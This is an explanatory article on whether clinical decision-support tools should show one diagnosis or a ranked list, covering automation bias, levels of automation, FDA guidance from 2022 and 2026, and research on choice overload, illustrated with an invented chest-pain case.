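# When a clinical AI tool lists several answers and the clinician must choose

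## Output formats, automation bias and the clinician's task

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. Work on INTERNIST-1, a program that ranked possible diseases, began at the University of Pittsburgh in 1972. Two similar programs, Iliad at the University of Utah and DXplain at the Massachusetts General Hospital, followed in the 1980s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now rank possible diseases from a plain description of the patient. Designers of these tools must choose how to present the advice. A tool may give a single recommendation, meaning one diagnosis or treatment, with or without reasons, or a candidate list, which names several and leaves the choice to the clinician. Supporters of lists think they keep the clinician thinking, and United States device rules have favoured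 lists. Critics answer that a list leaves the clinician with the hardest part of the job, and with the responsibility if the choice turns out badly.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with severe chest pain that began suddenly forty minutes ago. He also feels it in his back, and he has had high blood pressure for years. His electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) shows changes that fit a heart attack but don't prove one. A nurse has found that his blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right.

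Several conditions could explain this. In a heart attack, a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle of blood. In an aortic dissection, the inner wall of the body's largest artery tears and blood pushes between the layers. The other candidates are a clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism), inflammation of the sac around the heart (pericarditis) and a spasm of the gullet. The set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings is the differential diagnosis, and the doctor narrows it by asking, examining and testing. Narrowing it matters here because doctors treat a heart attack with blood-thinning drugs, which can kill a patient with a dissection. A CT scan of the aorta would tell the two apart, but it would take time, during which a heart attack would destroy more muscle.

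Suppose that the man has a dissection, as the uneven blood pressures suggest, and that the software rates a heart attack as likelier. The doctor might see any of these:

| Format | On the screen |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis | Heart attack |
| One diagnosis with reasons | Heart attack. The sudden severe pain, his age, his long history of high blood pressure and the ECG changes all fit. |
| Ranked list of five | 1. Heart attack; 2. Aortic dissection; 3. Pulmonary embolism; 4. Pericarditis; 5. Spasm of the gullet |
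| List with probabilities | Heart attack 55%; aortic dissection 25%; pulmonary embolism 10%; pericarditis 6%; spasm of the gullet 4% |

The same computation could produce all four outputs. The bare diagnosis gives the doctor nothing to check it against. With the reasons, she can at least notice that none of them concerns the blood pressures. Both lists show her that dissection is a possibility, and the probabilities also show how much less likely the tool rated it than its first answer.

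*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that tested real versions of these screens. Radiologists saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a best guess with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses in falling order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The list was the longest, averaging about 209 words, compared with about 189 for the step-by-step reasoning and 63 for the best guess.

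### What a good score for a list leaves undone

The usual measure of a list is its top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first k items. The list for the man with chest pain puts heart attack first and the right diagnosis second, so it fails at k = 1 and succeeds at k = 2 and above. Over the 20 cases in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's lists had a top-1 accuracy of 65% and a top-5 accuracy of 80%. The right diagnosis was first in 13 cases, lower down in three and missing in four. When the researchers asked for a single answer instead, GPT-4 got 75% right, so the first item on the list was not always the best answer the model could give, although a gap of two cases in 20 could easily be chance.

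Studies of language models often report top-k accuracy, the more generous figure. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) asked three models for their top five diagnoses in difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital, and counted a case as accurate if any of a model's answers matched the final diagnosis by category in the International Classification of Diseases. This is a fair test of whether a model can produce the right diagnosis at all, but a poor guide to whether a doctor given the list would treat the right disease. Top-k accuracy never falls as k grows, and a list of every known cause of chest pain would score close to 100% without helping an emergency doctor decide which one to treat.

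The doctor still has to find out which of the five conditions the man has, and to decide what to do before she is certain. If the probabilities in the last format are accurate, then of 100 patients with those figures, 65 have a heart attack or a clot in the lungs, for which blood thinners are standard treatment, and 25 have a dissection, for which blood thinners are dangerous. The software ranks the conditions by likelihood, not danger, so the ranking does not settle whether to start the drug now or scan first. That depends on how much harm each mistake would do, how long the scanner takes, and findings such as the blood pressures, which the software may not have had. Many experienced doctors would want to rule out the dissection before giving anything, even at a probability of 25%. The doctor may also have to decide before she can adequately check other information.

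### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers who study how people work with machines first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) defines for clinicians.

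A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, the doctor reads "heart attack" and gives the blood thinner, even though the two blood pressures are on the chart in front of her. An omission error is failing to notice something or act on it because the system did not prompt the doctor to. For example, the screen shows only "heart attack", or five conditions that don't include dissection, and the doctor never orders the scan. Both errors can happen to the same patient, who then gets a drug he should not have had and misses a scan he needed.

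The opposite mistake is under-reliance, or rejecting automated advice that is right. Suppose the software correctly puts dissection first, but the doctor has seen it raise three false alarms that week, so she dismisses the suggestion and treats the patient for a heart attack. A format that made doctors distrust everything on the screen would reduce commission errors but increase under-reliance, so a fair comparison of formats has to count both.

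Lists also make commission errors harder to count. Suppose a patient has a dissection, and the doctor chooses "heart attack" from the top of a list that has dissection second. Her mistake could count as following wrong advice or as overlooking right advice. Spitzer and colleagues measured adherence to the first item and reported results for all five items separately. By the first measure, this doctor followed wrong advice.

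A wrong suggestion can greatly reduce a clinician's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks). The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. These results do not apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and 30% is a high error rate. Readers saw only one suggestion per image, so the study cannot show whether a list would have protected them.

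*Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Why trained people defer to a screen

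Effort is part of the explanation. People tend to take the cognitive path of least resistance, as *Black Box Warning* puts it, and accepting an answer is less work than testing it. To test an answer of "heart attack", the doctor has to repeat the blood pressures, read the ECG afresh and ring the scanner. Once a plausible answer is on the screen, the search can feel finished. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes automation bias this way: clinicians accept the guidance and stop looking for evidence that would confirm it. A list prevents this only if the doctor compares the items, because accepting the top one is almost as quick as accepting a single answer.

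Clinicians may also believe that the tool's analysis is better than their own. A tool that was built on more ECGs than any doctor will read in a career, and was right about the last ten patients, gains trust even though it may be wrong about the next one. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this trust with their ten correct suggestions. Language models might increase it further, because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the output warrants. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested it directly. A list with probabilities does at least show some uncertainty, provided the doctor reads past the first line.

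People who share a task often put in less effort than they would alone, and a doctor can come to treat the software as a colleague who has already done the checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians may be transferring responsibility for the decision to the machine, and cites reports that the effect is strongest when the machine's output is that a case is normal. A list of answers could weaken this effect, because it visibly leaves the last step to the doctor, or strengthen it, because she may assume that the software has done the searching and that nothing outside the list is worth considering.

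The same article adds that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. These conditions are common in an emergency department at six in the morning.

### The ten levels of automation

The question of how many options a machine should show is much older than clinical AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. A level of automation is how much of a decision the machine does, from showing all the options to acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a shorter version of the scale. It looks like this when the right-hand column applies it to the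 man with chest pain:

| Level | What the computer does | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor works alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Every known cause of sudden chest pain appears |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Five candidates appear |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Heart attack" appears |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | A pump starts the blood thinner when the doctor presses "yes" |
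| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The pump starts in 60 seconds unless the doctor stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The pump starts and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The doctor learns of the drug if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The doctor may never learn of the drug |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The doctor has no part in it |

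The dispute over candidate lists is about levels 2, 3 and 4. The differences between them are clearer in Sheridan and Verplank's original three-page table, which includes detail that the short version omits (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*). The table divides the work into functions, including getting the options, selecting one and approving it. The computer gets the options and the doctor selects from them when the tool gives a candidate list, but when it gives a single recommendation, the computer also selects and the doctor approves. Going from level 3 to level 4 therefore changes the doctor's job from choosing to checking. Much of the argument is over which of those jobs people do better, which experimenters have also studied in pilots and control-room operators.

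The scale is coarse for clinical screens. It puts a bare diagnosis and a diagnosis with reasons at level 4, and both kinds of list at level 3, although a list that gave its top item 95% would be hard to distinguish from a single recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues added some precision by separating four types of activity (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can be automated to a different degree. Software that reads an ECG and ranks five diagnoses does much of the analysis but leaves the decision to the clinician.

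Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels are in the right order. If the machine can filter the options and the human has no other way of knowing what they are, the machine may hold more of the power, even though getting the options looks like a smaller job than selecting one. If the list omits dissection, the doctor isn't offered the choice that could save the man. An emergency doctor has other sources, including her training and the patient, so the objection is strongest for a junior doctor or one working outside her specialty.

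They also object that later users applied the table to whole activities, although its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Care for sudden chest pain takes many steps. The doctor examines, tests, treats and changes her mind, and a list that helps five minutes in may be useless once the scan comes back at minute thirty.

### Work, blame and liability

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats both commission and omission errors as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the clinician's judgement to the algorithm. Critics of candidate lists fear the opposite, that the lists shift responsibility onto the clinician. They may mean responsibility for mental work, blame or legal liability, and one of these can shift without the others.

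Mental work is the thinking a doctor does between reading the screen and acting. She recalls how each of the five conditions usually looks, compares them with the findings and picks a test. A list requires more of this work than a single answer does, at least from a doctor who would have accepted the single answer without checking it. For a doctor who would have checked it properly, the list may save some work because it already gives the alternatives.

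Blame depends on how other people judge her afterwards. Suppose the man dies after getting the blood thinner. If the screen showed only "heart attack", his family and her colleagues may direct some of their anger at the software. If dissection was second on a list, they are likely to ask why she passed over it, however weak the evidence for it looked at the time.

Legal liability determines who must compensate the family under local law, and that person need not be the one who did most of the work or deserves most of the blame. A court could hold the doctor liable for accepting a single wrong answer, even though the software did most of the work. If the law already makes her liable in that case, a developer who replaces the single answer with a list gives her more to do and more to be blamed for, but barely changes her legal position.

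## The case for listing several options

Supporters of candidate lists want the computer to list the possibilities and the doctor to choose between them. Software can search hundreds of diseases without tiring, but it cannot examine the patient or ask him what he wants. This view has been unusually influential in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, made it part of the test for which software it does not regulate.

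### Judgement, premature closure and uncertainty

Clinicians usually have information that the software lacks. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed intensive-care staff about how they make decisions, such as when a patient can leave the unit. One nurse called good vital signs "stage 1". Staff hesitate longer over a patient who has already come back from the ward three or four times than over someone recovering from a first operation. A doctor said that you have to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient. Staff also need to know whether a suitable ward has a free bed and enough nurses. Software that used only vital signs could wrongly classify a patient as ready to leave because its data omitted these other factors. Supporters of lists conclude that the clinician, who has more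 information, should make the choice.

The case for listing several options is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. A man with chest pain probably has one disease, so most of the diagnoses on his list are wrong. A patient with kidney failure may have several acceptable treatments, and the best one depends partly on how she wants to live. A single recommendation would hide a choice that she and her doctor ought to discuss.

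For diagnosis, the main argument is that a list counters premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering others before she has checked it. If she sees "aortic dissection" listed below "heart attack", she has a reason to compare the blood pressures in the patient's two arms. A screen showing only "heart attack" would not give her that reason. One of the doctors whom Clark and colleagues interviewed admitted that clinicians forget a lot of options. A nurse said she would take a prompt from the software as an aid to thinking rather than an annoyance.

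The lists that Spitzer and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how many errors a doctor could catch by weighing every item. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven cases. In three of them, the right answer was lower on the list, so the doctor had a chance of correcting the error. In the other four, no item was right, and the list could at most make her doubtful enough to look elsewhere.

Supporters also value lists because they convey uncertainty. A single answer of "heart attack" looks the same whether the software gives it a probability of 55% or 99%. A second and third item at least show the doctor that other diagnoses are possible. But if a tool always lists five diagnoses, the doctor can't tell from the list's length whether a case is textbook or puzzling. The tool also needs to show probabilities, or shorten the list when its confidence is higher.

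### What the intensive-care clinicians preferred

Clark and colleagues held two online group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from a large teaching hospital in Bristol. The participants thought that clinicians would take up a recommendation more readily if the software presented it as "options available to you" rather than "you should do this". One doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and wanted to see the data and make their own decision. Another would trust software less if it repeatedly flagged that a patient could go to the ward than if it listed the factors in favour of discharge.

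The participants compared two ways of wording one recommendation, so this result does not show that they favored lists. A tool could use the softer wording for a single suggestion or a bossy wording for five. The participants also expected the softer wording to make clinicians more likely to accept the advice, which is good when the advice is right but could increase commission errors when it is wrong. The study collected opinions and did not measure decisions, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

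The doctor who disliked being told what to do also raised a good objection to lists. The doctor asked what would happen if the software offered three options but left out a fourth, "and now I'm just thinking about those three options". Premature closure can happen around a list as well as around a single answer. In response to both worries, Clark and colleagues advised designers to offer suggestions, backed by evidence, in a form that prompts clinicians to think independently. They also recommended short summaries with more detail on request, because intensive-care staff already have too much to read.

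Seven people from one hospital cannot represent intensive care as a whole, and none of those interviewed were consultants (senior doctors). The study best supports the claim that some clinicians dislike taking orders from a computer.

### The four criteria of the 21st Century Cures Act

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. This matters to developers because the FDA can require them to obtain its clearance or approval before they sell a device. Software is excluded from that definition only if it meets all four criteria below, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. The right-hand column applies the criteria, as the FDA interprets them, to software for the man with chest pain.

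| Criterion | What the Act requires | The man with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system | Software that reads the ECG trace itself fails; software that uses a doctor's written report of the ECG can pass |
| 2 | Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines | His symptoms, blood pressures and test results count as medical information |
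| 3 | Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A ranked list of five diagnoses can pass; "heart attack" alone fails |
| 4 | Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them | The software fails, because she is unlikely to have time for the review |

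The exemption covers only software for professionals. A tool that gives the same recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, whatever its format.

The preference for lists came from the FDA's interpretation of the four criteria, none of which mentions a list. Criterion 3 uses the plural "recommendations", but Congress did not say how many a tool must show at once or whether one recommendation for one patient would be enough.

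### How the FDA turned a preference into a rule

The FDA published that interpretation in September 2022, in guidance that the consultancy Innolitics transcribed as *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). FDA guidance is not binding, but it shows developers how the agency expects to treat their products. The FDA read criterion 3 as covering software that informs a clinician's decision, but not software that replaces or directs her judgement. To distinguish them, it considered the level of automation and whether the decision was time-critical.

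The FDA wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output or solution" than when it gives a list of options or complete information, because a user who receives one output is more likely to accept it without considering other information. Software that provided lists of options, prioritized lists or lists of next steps could therefore meet criterion 3. Software that provided a specific diagnosis, course of treatment or follow-up directive did not meet it, nor did software for time-critical decisions.

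This is the premature-closure argument written into regulation, and it gave developers a strong incentive to list several options. A company with a model that ranked diagnoses could avoid device regulation by showing the top five instead of the top one, provided its tool met the other criteria. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that the rule forced developers to build artificial choices. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, was among those who feared that developers would limit what their generative AI tools could do in order to stay exempt.

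The argument that lists show uncertainty did not fit well with the FDA's 2022 guidance, which also treated a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" as a specific output that failed criterion 3. On a literal reading, the list that gave heart attack 55% and dissection 25% could have failed while the same list without the numbers passed. If so, developers had a legal reason to remove the figures that would show the doctor how uncertain the answers were.

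A list was never enough by itself, because the tool also had to meet criterion 4, and a list of disease names with no explanation would not meet it. The FDA gives the example of software that lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. This software meets the criterion if the use is not time-critical and the clinician can see which practice guidelines the software applies, how the patient's details match the guidelines' conditions, and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

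### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026, without first seeking public comment, and reissued it on 29 January. The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 but still listed the January version as final in early September.

Under the new text, a list or prioritized list of preventive, diagnostic or treatment options still meets criterion 3, as long as the software is not intended to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. A specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive still fails it. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the legal requirements for devices.

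| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List or prioritized list | Meets criterion 3, unless the software supports a time-critical decision or aims to replace or direct the clinician's judgement | Meets criterion 3, unless the software aims to replace or direct the clinician's judgement |
| One specific diagnosis or treatment | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
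| Risk score for one disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA has deleted this statement and gives some risk scores as examples of software against which it will not enforce |
| Statement that a single output may cause more automation bias than a list | Part of the explanation of criterion 3 | Deleted |
| Automation bias in general | Mainly under criterion 3 | Under criterion 4 |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |

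Under the guidance, software that gives a single recommendation remains a device, but the FDA chooses not to act against it. Some lawyers have overstated this change. The law firm Cooley, for example, tells its clients in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that such software can now count as "non-device" software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe the change correctly in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* and point out that the FDA can still withdraw its discretion later. They find it unclear why the agency did not simply widen its reading of criterion 3.

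*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides that the two FDA officials presented on 11 March, includes an example of software that uses a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to give the clinician a differential diagnosis. The software may show several diagnoses, or only one "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", and the clinician then reviews, revises and finalizes the result. The slides classify this software as meeting every criterion except criterion 3, so the FDA would exercise its discretion. The FDA would not do so for software that establishes a definitive diagnosis from medical images or waveforms.

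This example comes close to what supporters of lists say they want, because clinicians get some indication of how open the question is from the number of diagnoses on the screen. Under it, a developer could not show "heart attack" alone for the man with chest pain, because the software puts dissection at 25%, which is too high to count as highly improbable.

The other example concerns chronic low back pain. The software takes the patient's history, the duration of the symptoms and the documented findings, and recommends one care pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. The FDA would not enforce its requirements here either. If the software did the same for acute back pain after an injury, or in another emergency that might need immediate treatment, it would fail criterion 4 and remain under FDA oversight.

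It is hard to see why only one option is clinically appropriate in the back-pain example. Two doctors could reasonably disagree about when to refer a patient with chronic pain to a surgeon, and the software is designed to choose between the pathways. The same doubt applies to another of the FDA's examples, software that recommends a specific antibiotic, because many infections respond to more than one. Perhaps the FDA means that one option is clearly best, or that guidelines favour it. As the National Law Review article notes, the FDA does not explain in the guidance how it will decide, so a cautious developer still has a reason to choose a list, which meets criterion 3 without depending on the FDA's discretion.

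### Urgent decisions and criterion 4

Several readers mistakenly thought that the FDA had dropped its concerns about automation bias and urgency. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), which Mondaq (2026) also carried, says that the FDA removed its discussion of the level of automation, automation bias and time-critical decisions, and that this widened the ways clinicians could use non-device software. It does not mention that the discussion now appears under criterion 4. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that many people made the same mistake about time-critical use.

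The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendations. The 2022 version had the same sentence. The 2026 version adds that the FDA will consider the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether a clinician can do this review. It also keeps the definitions of automation bias, commission errors and omission errors. Faruq and Deoras told their audience that time-critical use was still a consideration under criterion 4.

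Little has changed in practice for software that supports urgent decisions. It used to fail two criteria, but failing one is enough to make it a device. The new enforcement discretion does not help, because it applies only to software that meets all the other criteria. One example in the slides resembles the case of the man with chest pain. Software that uses ECG reports and heart enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack is a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions. Replacing the single diagnosis with a list of five would resolve the objection under criterion 3, but the software would still fail criterion 4.

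It is unclear what counts as "time-critical". The FDA will exercise discretion over a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it fails criterion 4. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that developers cannot tell from the guidance where the line falls between those cases. The lawyers at Cooley object more broadly that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, so an exemption that excludes such decisions leaves out much of medicine. That is true, but it does not answer the FDA's point that a doctor in a hurry cannot check the basis of the advice.

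### The evidence behind the preference for lists

Cooley's lawyers also object that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias by citing a single article from 2004, written before smartphones became ubiquitous. The article is Cummings (2004), *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, a six-page paper from a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

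The age of Cummings's paper is the weaker part of the objection. Cummings argues that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contradictory information or fail to look for it, and that urgency can make this worse. Smartphones have not obviously changed this tendency. Later evidence from medicine, including the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, supports the general concern.

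In 2022 the FDA suggested that people may be more prone to automation bias when they see one output than when they see several. Cummings's argument, by contrast, is about reliance on computer-generated solutions in general. It gives a reason to worry about a single answer, but also about the first item of a ranked list.

The FDA has also changed which statement its footnote on automation bias supports. In the 2022 text, as Innolitics transcribed it, the footnote comes directly after the statement that a user is more likely to accept a single output as correct. In 2026, the FDA cites Cummings after the statement that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action. The paper fits the second statement much better, as its title suggests.

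The FDA's 2026 guidance keeps the preference for lists but drops the behavioural argument the agency first gave for it. The FDA now relies on the wording of the Act, arguing that software that gives a specific output fails criterion 3 because its purpose is not to support or provide recommendations. Courts and developers may or may not find that reading persuasive, but it involves no prediction about how doctors respond to what the software shows them.

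To support the FDA's 2022 prediction, researchers would have to give clinicians the same system's advice in both formats and compare commission errors and under-reliance between the two groups. The FDA describes no such experiment in its explanation of either version.

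## The case for one recommendation with its reasoning

When a medical question has only one accepted answer, a tool that must list several can only add answers that nobody recommends. Suppose a woman who is twenty weeks pregnant has syphilis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends only penicillin, because no other drug has been shown to protect the baby reliably. If she is allergic to penicillin, doctors should desensitise her by giving tiny, rising doses until she tolerates the drug, and then treat her with it. A tool that must offer a choice might list penicillin first and doxycycline second. Doctors use doxycycline for allergic patients who aren't pregnant, so a doctor who sees "penicillin allergy" in the notes could easily choose it as a fallback.

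Opponents of required lists would rather the tool give its best answer and show its reasoning, so that the clinician can check one argument instead of sorting through several.

### Who objected to the 2022 rule

In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw its 2022 guidance. The coalition wanted the agency to say that software can "recommend a single diagnosis or single treatment pathway", as Fox reports in *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*. It pointed out that the 21st Century Cures Act does not require more than one recommendation, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*. It also argued that Congress meant to exempt software that lets physicians see how it reached its answer, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported. On that reading, showing physicians the reasoning is what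 protects patients, regardless of how many answers the software gives.

The coalition's members had money at stake. FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA’s Clinical Decision Software Guidance* quotes the coalition's description of its members, who include software developers "that have been traditionally unregulated", makers of IT infrastructure and makers of regulated devices. Fox also lists patient groups, clinical societies, health care providers and insurers among the coalition's stakeholders.

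Industry was split over the guidance. MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions in ECG data, found its clarity helpful. They probably had less to lose, because software that analyses ECG signals fails the first criterion of the Act however many answers it gives, and sepsis is often an emergency.

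Scott Danzis and Olivia Dworkin, lawyers at Covington & Burling, give the clearest account of the objection in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (2026). They write that critics said the rule made developers "engineer artificial choice into tools" even where guidelines clearly favoured one option. Danzis chairs the firm's medical device industry group, so he too works for the companies the rule affects. Covington adds in a note to clients that developers found it hard to satisfy the FDA while following established best practice.

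Other critics objected to the guidance on different grounds. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition in July 2023, arguing that the FDA was restricting the information physicians could receive and so might be violating the First Amendment. Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, asked the FDA what evidence it had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. His letter, which the Senate HELP Committee (2024) published, does not mention lists, but his question about evidence is fair, because the FDA had based its preference for lists partly on automation bias.

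The critics had little evidence too. Fox's summary of the coalition's petition has seven main points about the law, innovation, public health and the FDA's workload, but none about how clinicians behave when they see a list. It is an exaggeration to say that the rule forced anyone to invent alternatives, because a company could keep its single recommendation and accept regulation as a device. The FDA also accepted lists of next steps, which need not contain a second treatment. The tool for the pregnant woman could have listed allergy testing, desensitisation and penicillin.

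### What the 2026 exception leaves open

With its enforcement discretion of January 2026, the FDA accepted the critics' main example, the case in which only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency gave no test for such cases, and the exception lets developers sell the software without going to the FDA beforehand, so the developer will usually decide first whether a case qualifies. The FDA can disagree later, but the developer has the most to gain from deciding that only one option is appropriate.

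Clinical guidelines would work well as a perhaps more neutral test of how many options to show for syphilis in pregnancy, but in other areas they conflict, go out of date or leave the choice to the doctor. The right number of options also depends on the patient, while a developer designs one product for thousands of patients. A tool should give one answer for the pregnant woman with syphilis, but if she were not pregnant and had a penicillin allergy, it should give more than one, including doxycycline.

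Covington highlights an example from the guidance that has the same problem. The software reads a radiologist's written findings, drafts a summary for the patient's report and recommends one specific diagnosis. The FDA may exercise discretion if the software relies on "well-understood and accepted sources" and does not analyse the image itself. Some findings point to one disease, but others fit three or four, and the developer cannot know in advance which kind the software will receive.

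### How an extra option can change a decision

Psychologists have better evidence than the lawyers that an added option can do harm. For *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Redelmeier and Shafir mailed a survey to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 (77%) replied. The physicians read about a patient with osteoarthritis of the hip whose doctor was about to refer him to a surgeon after several drugs had failed. One version of the case mentioned one drug he had not tried, and the other mentioned two. The physicians had to decide whether to start a new drug.

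With one drug available, 72% of physicians prescribed it, according to the paper's abstract. With two available, only 53% prescribed either. This is odd, because a doctor who thinks the first drug is better than nothing should still think so after learning that another exists. Redelmeier and Shafir attribute the drop to some physicians finding it hard to choose between the two and avoiding the difficulty by prescribing neither. They saw a similar pattern among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons who had to decide which patient should have surgery on a neck artery first. Adding a third patient who resembled one of the original two made the specialists more likely to pick the other.

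Applied to software, the finding suggests that showing a second treatment could lead a doctor to give none. But these physicians were answering a questionnaire, with no software to advise them on which drug was better. A ranked list gives an undecided doctor an easy reason to take the first item, so the result counts most against unranked lists of similar treatments. It shows that the physicians' decisions depended on something that should have been irrelevant, but not that those who declined to prescribe were wrong. There may be good reasons not to try yet another drug on a patient for whom several have failed.

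The effect may also depend on who is deciding. Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, tested for the same bias in academic physicians and found that those who supervised students seemed less prone to it. Teaching may give doctors practice in explaining their choices. But a difference between subgroups in one survey is weak evidence, and doctors who choose to teach may differ in other ways.

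Extra options can also move a decision towards a particular answer. In *Are More Options Always Better?*, Schwartz and Chapman (1999) gave doctors in training a choice of drugs for several patients. The doctors were more likely to pick a given drug when the choices also included a slightly worse version of it, because the comparison made the better drug look good. A tool that adds weak alternatives to its list could have the same effect, even if its developer didn't intend it.

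Diagnosis is different because the number of diseases on the screen doesn't change which one the patient has, though it does affect doctors' estimates. Physicians tend to give a lower probability for "something else" than the total they give when they estimate the same possibilities one by one. For the man with chest pain, naming dissection might therefore help the doctor take it seriously, but naming three rare diseases as well might make her overestimate their likelihood. The equivalent of prescribing neither drug is to postpone treatment and order another test, which might be the right decision for him.

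### What the research on choice overload adds

Marketing researchers have studied the same question on a much larger scale, under the name of choice overload. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery shop. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at the table bought jam when it displayed 6 jams, compared with about 3% when it displayed 24.

Later experiments often failed to find anything similar. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was almost zero, although results varied widely between experiments. They found no set of conditions sufficient to produce overload. People who already knew what they liked tended to do better with more choice.

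Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload: A Conceptual Review and Meta-Analysis*, analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants and reached a different conclusion. They found that four factors reliably predict when extra options do harm: how hard the options are to compare, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they have to choose or are only looking. Once they allowed for these factors, the number of options had a significant effect overall.

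The two analyses agree more than they first seem to. If extra options hurt in some conditions and help in others, one would expect an average effect of zero. The analyses disagree on whether anyone can tell those conditions apart in advance. If Chernev and colleagues are right, extra options are likely to hurt the doctor with the chest-pain patient, because the diseases are hard to compare, the task is difficult and she has to choose. Her training should counteract this, because she knows much better what she is looking for than a shopper choosing among 24 jams does.

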